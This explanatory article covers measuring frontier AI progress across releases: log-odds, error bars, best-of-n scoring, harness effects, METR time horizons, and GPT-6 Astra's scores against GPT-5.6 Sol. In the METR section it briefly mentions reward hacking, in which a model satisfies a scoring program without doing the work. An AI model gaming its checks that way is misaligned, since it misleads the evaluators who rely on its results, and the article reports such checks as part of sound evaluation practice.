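# How frontier AI models' performance on sub-tasks changes with each release, and what this says about embodied tasks

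## How progress from one model release to the next is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, and now images, and can answer questions, write programs and operate other software. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each release is treated as a new generation and compared with the same developer's previous one, as Claude Opus 4.6 is with Opus 4.5. Developers and outside testers run every generation on many standard tests, called benchmarks, and the gains usually differ from one benchmark to the next.

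Those differences matter in practice because large jobs consist of sub-tasks, which a tester can score separately, and a job can fail on any of them. The differences matter especially for embodied tasks, which require a model to sense and change the physical world, or a simulation of it, through a robot.

For example, Anthropic had two teams of people, one with help from Claude, work through a set of programming tasks on a robot dog, and later gave the same tasks to its model Claude Opus 4.7. The sub-tasks included connecting to the dog's video camera, connecting to its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and detecting a beach ball. The human teams' times are the baseline, against which the model's times are compared. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts, and sets how many attempts it gets. If the next three generations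 of the model all detected the ball in every trial, that sub-task would be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguished between models, although the three might still differ a good deal with a smaller ball or in worse light. Full marks on every sub-task also wouldn't guarantee end-to-end success, which means completing the whole job in one attempt, with every step in sequence.

### What a percentage point is worth

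Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50% to 55% on one sub-task and from 90% to 95% on another. Both gains are five percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the model's failures (from 50 per 100 attempts to 45), while the second removes half (from 10 to 5), which matters much more to anyone who has to deal with the failures.

A common way to put such gains on one scale is to convert the success rate p into log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 at 50%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 19 to 1 at 95%. Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, nearly four times as much.

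| Success rate, before and after | Gain in percentage points | Share of failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 99% to 99.5% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.70 |

The scale is symmetrical, so doubling a tiny success rate counts as much as halving a tiny failure rate. Users may not value the two equally, because a robot that drops 90% of plates is about as useless as one that drops 95%.

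Using log-odds also assumes that a model can reach 100%, which isn't possible on some tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, was for years the standard test of language models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 removed 13% of the remaining failures if the maximum is taken as 100%, but about 31% if it is taken as the highest reachable score. Lee thinks scores in this range are close enough for the differences to be noise, and developers have stopped reporting them.

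### Whether scores can show how much better a model is

Log-odds put gains on a common scale, but they do not show what that scale measures. In his essay *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank models and do very little else. To say that one generation was a big leap and the next a small one, an analyst needs an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis holds that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

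The argument has two links, one from the score to the skill that the test measures and one from that skill to whatever the reader cares about. Both links can be imprecise and still support a ranking: if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. The size of a score difference is meaningful only if both links are almost as exact as laws of nature, and for benchmarks they are nowhere near that. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. Equal steps in score would mean quite different things in the two cases.

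Lewis considers the log-odds repair and rejects it. This method treats each question as a contest between the model and the test, and takes the log-odds of winning as the model's strength. On the maths test the pupils' odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first has 2.25 times the odds of the second. Log-odds would give a proper interval scale if every question separated strong from weak pupils equally sharply, but the questions in real benchmarks don't. Even if they did, the scale would measure only how well a model answers those questions, which Lewis considers the wrong thing to measure.

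Lizka Vaintrob made a related point in an earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point increase in score means that the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 fairly similar problems required. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking which additional problems the model solved.

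The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A commenter on Lewis's cross-post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this index correlates at 0.85 with time horizons, a measure based on how long a task takes skilled humans. Lewis accepts that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. This supports the ranking of models, but two measures can rise together while differing completely in the size of each step. Another commenter asked whether the exact shape of the curve matters much if every measure is improving. It probably doesn't for many purposes, but it does for predicting a date, because extending a straight line assumes that the steps are equal.

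The best reply starts from Vaintrob's exception for measures that have natural units. If someone wants to know how often a robot will carry a plate from the counter to the stove without dropping it, the success rate on that task answers the question directly, and Lewis's second link is not needed. The same is true of minutes to completion. Lewis would probably not object, since the essay's advice is to "deflate to specifics". This reply seems right, and it is more useful for embodied sub-tasks than for exam questions, because many embodied sub-tasks are things somebody wants done. However, a success rate measured in a tidy laboratory kitchen applies only to that kitchen, and no set of such rates can show that a new model is 20% better at robotics.

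### Sampling error

Even a measure with perfect units comes from a finite number of trials. A fair coin that lands heads 20 times in 35 tosses surprises nobody, yet 20 out of 35 is 57%. Models are no different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the typical distance between a measured success rate and the long-run rate behind it, the standard error:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

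Here p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. With p = 0.5 and n = 35, the standard error is 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 17 points. A model that succeeds in about half of 35 trials could therefore have a true success rate from roughly 33% to 67%.

The difference between two models' scores is subject to the sampling error in both. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). With 35 trials per model and scores near 50%, that is about 12 points, so the gap has to exceed about 23 points to be distinguishable from chance. A rise from 50% to 65% would therefore not show that the new model is better. Detecting a measured gap of 10 points would take about 190 trials per model, and a gap of 5 points about 770. Software tests can often run that many trials, but robot tests usually can't, because someone has to put the objects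 back in place after each one.

Chance variation across a small number of trials can make even progress look very uneven. If a new generation truly improved from 50% to 60% on each of ten sub-tasks, and each model had 35 trials per sub-task, the measured gains would typically range from about −8 to about +28 points. On average, two of the ten sub-tasks would appear to have got worse.

Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, as Miller recommends, reduces the error whenever the two tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, the 23 points in the example shrink to about 17. For a robot, this means using the same object positions and starting poses for both models.

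Repeated trials can make a result look more precise than it is. Five attempts at each of seven room layouts give less information than 35 independent trials, because a model that fails in a layout once will probably fail there again. If all five attempts at a layout always turn out alike, the trials amount to only seven observations, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 37 points. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

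The simple formula fails when trials are few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small sets of test results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. At a score of 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width, so three failures in three attempts would imply that a model can never succeed. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval, which still has a nonzero width at those scores. The Wilson interval extends up to 56% after three failures in three attempts, and down to 72% after ten successes in ten.

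Bowyer and colleagues also warn that if a large benchmark is split into sub-tasks, each sub-task needs its own interval, based on its own trials. A test with 500 trials spread evenly over 20 sub-tasks has 25 for each.

### Best run and average run

Testers also have to choose whether to report the average score over several attempts or the best one. The two can differ widely on a task that a model either completes or doesn't. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Its expected score is therefore 20% if testers report the average, and about 89% if they report the best of ten attempts.

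Reporting the best of several runs also changes how large a generation's gain appears. It is a good way to detect the first signs of an ability but a poor way to track later improvement. If the success rate per run rises from 2% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs rises from 18% to 65%, and the new model looks like a breakthrough. If the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, that chance rises only from 89% to 99%, so the improvement is barely visible.

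This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model has a 20% success rate because it always succeeds in one kitchen out of five and never in the other four. Ten attempts in the same kitchen then achieve no more than one.

Whether a model's best attempt or its reliability matters more depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer can run ten attempts, test each and keep the one that works, but a robot that breaks a plate on its first attempt can't undo the damage. Anthropic reports from its own robot tests that a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training can "on a good run" move a plate from a counter to a stove, and that reliability lags behind but improves with each generation.

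### What else changes between two releases

Two scores can differ for reasons other than the models themselves, and the first to check is the harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Differences that large can exceed the gain from one model generation to the next. Testers can hold the harness fixed to compare models, or give each model the best harness available to find out what is now possible, though the second approach measures the model and harness together. In robot tests, the harness includes the control interface, which sets the level at which the model commands the machine, from motor forces to instructions in everyday language.

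Smaller differences in test settings can also combine to change a score. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs of the same model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, which testers often don't publish. Comparing an outside figure for an old model with the developer's figure for a new one could therefore show a ten-point gain even if the new model were no better.

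Scores also depend on the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may generate for itself before it answers. Developers often let a newer model think for longer, so a higher score may partly reflect the extra thinking. Too small a budget lowers the score. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, needs more than 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) for a proper run on GPQA Diamond, and that some companies hosting the model cut it off sooner. On a robot, longer thinking has a drawback that exams do not measure, because the robot's surroundings keep changing while the model thinks.

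Test leakage favours newer models. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the internet, and a model trained later has had more chances to absorb them. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test. Training on very similar problems is a form of leakage too, and can raise a score. Something similar could happen with robots if people publish working control code for a particular machine between tests. The newer model would then really be better at operating that machine, but this would be weak evidence that it had improved at operating an unfamiliar one.

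Developers can also train directly for a test, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overrate some models because of such training, and it runs its own tests partly to guard against selective publication. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a model has improved at the skill or was trained for the test. The practical way to check is to use a new test of the same skill that nobody could have trained for. Real ability should carry over to the new test, while gains from drilling the old questions should mostly disappear.

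## Software tasks: the growing length of work that models complete

Most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much one model has gained on another. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours. The measure does not include the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

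People arguing about the pace of AI often cite METR's chart of horizons against release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rated it above every other benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems. The chart also has many critics.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes, and the longest take many hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

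METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that this procedure gave no usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's figure for those.

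Each model then attempts every task six times, in a harness that gives it tools and a limit on time and tokens. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

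Suppose a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its log-odds are about +1.2 on the short tasks and −1.2 on the long ones. They fall by 2.4 over the four doublings from 15 minutes to four hours, so β is 0.6. The log-odds reach zero halfway, two doublings above 15 minutes, which gives a horizon of one hour. In the formula, α is 3.54, and 2^(3.54/0.6) is about 60 minutes. With the real data, METR chooses the α and β that make the whole record of successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to large families of similar tasks.

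GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about two hours and 17 minutes long (its time horizon), but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs a particular two-hour job done will therefore learn more from trying the model on it a few times than from the horizon.

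### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth in 2024 looked faster, at about four months per doubling, but one year of data was too little to be sure.

In January 2026, METR revised the suite and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets, differed most for GPT-4 and GPT-5:

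| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's revised estimates were lower for old models and higher for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR attributes the changes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

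The wide intervals also make the chart much weaker evidence about any single release than about ten releases in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which overlaps with much of the interval for Opus 4.5 (2.8 to 12.2 hours). The overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the difference between the two models, because both attempted the same tasks and a suite that happens to be hard lowers both results.

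In METR's latest figures, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, growth from one hour to 27 in the 20 months since March 2025 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The one-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different tasks, so this rate shouldn't be expected to match 3.6 months exactly.

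Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January forecast, so one surprising release was a poor reason to abandon a forecast based on the trend. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks changed.

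### Errors in the human times

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although it may come from a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

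The growth rate is understandably more reliable than the horizons. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate would change if the factor grew with task length. This could happen if METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

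METR's formula assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty, since each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by the same β. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption and instead estimate how difficulty rises with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They find that difficulty for the models hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

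The flat stretch might account for some of the apparent acceleration after 2023. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was near the bottom of it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was past it. For models in between, a modest improvement could double the horizon several times. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which lies entirely above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

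### Why measurement is getting harder

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. If a model completes nearly everything, METR has few failures from which to tell where its success declines, and the 50% point becomes a guess about tasks longer than those in the suite. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Lee had suggested a month earlier that the chart might soon be obsolete.

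The long tasks also have the weakest human data. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take. With so little data on long tasks, choices in the analysis affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on older ones.

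Adding longer tasks keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, doubling the length of the tasks keeps the benchmark useful for only 3.6 more months.

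Other work is hard to measure because no program can score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models' judgment may therefore be behind but still improving.

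One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method is much easier to apply when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded.

### If half the time isn't enough

Critics often object that METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. The fitted curve also gives horizons at higher success rates. The model in the worked example has a 50% horizon of one hour. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, because 80% success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the model reaches when the task length is halved 2.3 times. Its 99% horizon is about 18 seconds, because the log-odds rise to 4.60, which takes 7.7 halvings from one hour.

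The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be even wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, under a stricter requirement models would reach a given horizon later, but they could still reach it. With β at 0.6 and horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 80% success at a given task length about eight months after they reach 50%, and 99% about 28 months after 50%.

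The evidence for the first delay is fairly good. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, roughly three doublings from Opus 4.5 in less than half a year. The 28-month figure is much less certain. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. A model that always fails on certain kinds of task may also never reach 99% on a mixed suite, however short the tasks are.

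### Tidy tasks and real work

METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, have clear goals and rarely involve other people. The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so the time recorded for a task is closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who has worked on the code for years would need. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

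Naam argues that the resulting gap is large and growing. The essay, published on the same day as METR's November report, uses data that Google and OpenAI released on their own staff's use of AI. After Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, the models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Horizons projected from Epoch AI's capability index were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

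OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, in March and in October. These are enough for a rough fit by the method of the worked example, if the typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The last two rows are the result of that fit:

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
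| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fit | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fit | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still rapid. The 80% horizon barely changes, because the log-odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The same four percentages therefore give some support to both Naam's pessimism and METR's trend.

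The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change. OpenAI's success rates and task lengths are estimates, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

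At a 50% success rate, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR times. A difference that large would alone explain most of the gap, which makes the gap less damaging to METR than it looks. The gaps at 80% are larger, and they are a real problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to forecast what a company can safely hand over to a model.

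Success rates also vary widely between sub-tasks, which an average does not show. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

### Horizons in other domains

All of these results come from a few kinds of computer work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming, using websites and desktop software, and video. It added data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD.

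METR ran almost no new tests for this comparison. Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR fitted both the horizon and β as before. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine both values. For these, METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the formula predicted the model's actual score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and lengthened the human times for tasks that people often failed.

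Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks. With β at 0.6, a score of 50% implies a horizon of 20 minutes, and 73% implies 80 minutes. A score of 89% implies more than five hours, although no task takes longer than 80 minutes. A few points near the top of the scale can therefore change the horizon greatly, and METR warns that the method can produce large errors for horizons far from the typical task length.

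In science questions, mathematics and programming, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a program by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. A single sub-task, clicking accurately, may have caused much of this gap. OSWorld, which tests models on desktop tasks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure as text.

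Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for models on a mock mathematics contest. Driving was the only physical task in the comparison. Because Tesla's system is specialised for driving and METR measured it by a different method, the result is weak evidence of how quickly a general-purpose model would learn to control a robot.

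In some domains, longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so a time horizon means very little. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% at a video length of more than 1,000 minutes. According to METR, this is because a question about a long video usually requires no more steps than a question about a short one. When a longer task does require more steps and each must succeed, the chances multiply, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps in 90% of attempts but 100 steps in only 37%. The price of a job can be an equally poor guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the job paid.

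Progress on software tasks has sped up since July 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### How far behind a slower domain is

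If one domain's horizon is R times longer than another's, the lagging domain is log₂(R) doublings behind. Multiplying log₂(R) by the lagging domain's doubling time gives the time it needs to reach the leading domain's current horizon.

A domain with a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about 20 months if its horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about 39 months if it doubles every seven. METR estimated that computer use lagged by roughly two years, which is consistent with the doubling time of about four months it was measuring then. At the rate of Tesla's system, one doubling every 20 months, the same gap would take more than nine years to close.

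Errors in the ratio matter much less than errors in the growth rate. If the true ratio is 100 instead of 50, the lagging domain needs one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. If the doubling time is actually seven months, catching up from a ratio of 50 takes 19 months longer.

A domain whose time horizon doubles more slowly than software's falls further behind even as it improves. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months and another domain's every seven months, a 50-fold gap grows to about 150-fold within a year. METR found exponential growth or better in every domain it examined, but it examined very few with short horizons and could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stall. None of the domains it examined involved a general-purpose model controlling a robot, and results on a later drone-engineering test fell short of METR's software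 trend.

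## How one release, GPT-6 Astra, moved on many different tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship model. METR's chart follows one measure across many models, while the scores for this release cover mathematics, programming, medicine, office work and puzzle games, so they show how much the gains from a single generation can differ. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives both models' results on 31 tests of ability. Astra scored higher on all 31, but its lead ranged from 0.4 percentage points on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, to 92 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

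*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, also reports large gains, along with some declines. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores that vary greatly with the harness.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester | Harness or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | Artificial Analysis | Its own |
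| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 47 | 53 | Artificial Analysis | Its own, maximum effort |
| Coding Agent Index, September 9 | 55 | 62 | Artificial Analysis | Codex, OpenAI's programming harness |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer work through typed commands) | 39.9% | 59.1% | Artificial Analysis | Its own, maximum effort |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | OpenAI | Its own, best effort level |
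| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72% | 68% | Artificial Analysis | Codex |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | OpenAI | Its own, best effort level |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | OpenAI | Its own, best effort level |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | OpenAI | Its own, best effort level |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% | ARC Prize | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | 99.9% | ARC Prize | Provider Adapter |

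The gains are still very uneven on the log-odds scale. Astra gained about 2.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 0.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.02 on LifeSciBench. The FrontierMath percentages are almost exactly what a 41-problem test would give if Sol missed seven problems and Astra missed one. A later model could then solve at most one more problem than Astra, so the test is saturated.

Three measurements of Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 agree closely. OpenAI found 20.6 points, and Artificial Analysis found 19.2 in one harness and 19 in Codex, so the gain is unlikely to come from a quirk of one harness. This agreement is weaker evidence of a gain in computer work generally, because all three measurements used the same benchmark, which has only 66 tasks. On DeepSWE, the two testers disagree on whether Astra is better or worse than Sol. Both differences are small, so the two models are probably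 about equally good at it.

### Gains on parts and gains on whole tasks

ScreenSpot-Pro tests how accurately a model can click by asking it to locate items on a screen. Inaccurate clicking had held models back on desktop software. Astra scored 92.7% against Sol's 76.9%, which removes 68% of the failures. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole desktop tasks and gives partial credit, the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, which removes only 20% of the shortfall from a full score. Most of the remaining failures on desktop tasks must therefore have causes other than inaccurate clicking.

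The gain from Sol to Astra on AutomationBench was nine points under one scoring method and about 23 under another. The benchmark's tasks are business workflows, each with several objectives and some guardrails (rules the model must not break). Artificial Analysis gives a model credit for the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks a guardrail, and scored Sol at 60% and Astra at 69%. OpenAI reported 18.1% and 41.4%. It appears to have counted only workflows that a model completed in full, since Artificial Analysis found that Astra fully completed 41.6%.

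This is expected when several steps must all succeed. If a workflow has five independent objectives and the chance of completing each rises from 70% to 84%, the chance of completing all five rises from 17% to 42%. Partial credit makes progress visible earlier, while the success rate on whole workflows shows whether anyone could hand the work over to the model.

### Why the Intelligence Index first showed no gain

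Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. On version 4.1.1, in use when Astra came out, Astra scored 61.2 and the old model 60.9. With the same two models, Astra's lead grew to four points on a new version that Artificial Analysis (2026) published the next day, and to six points on version 4.3, which followed within days.

The revisions removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had saturated it. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 96.0% on it and Sol 94.6%, so it could add little to the gap between them. The revisions also replaced an older version of Terminal-Bench with the harder version 4.0, and added AutomationBench and two tests of office work. The index's publisher said it had planned the changes for months but held them back to keep the index stable during major launches.

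Under the index's published weights, two components that together count for 15% of the index account for nearly two thirds of the six-point gain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10%, so a gain of 19.2 points there adds 1.9. Another 5% depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Sol gave a wrong answer in 92% of such cases and Astra in 51%, which adds about two points. Anyone who cares little about command-line work or false answers would find the two models much closer than their scores of 53 and 47 suggest.

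The Coding Agent Index changed in a similar way. In July, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reported a score of 80 for Sol. Sol had 65.1 in OpenAI's launch table for Astra and 55 a few days later. Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, so comparing Astra's 62 with Sol's original 80 would make the newer model look far worse at programming.

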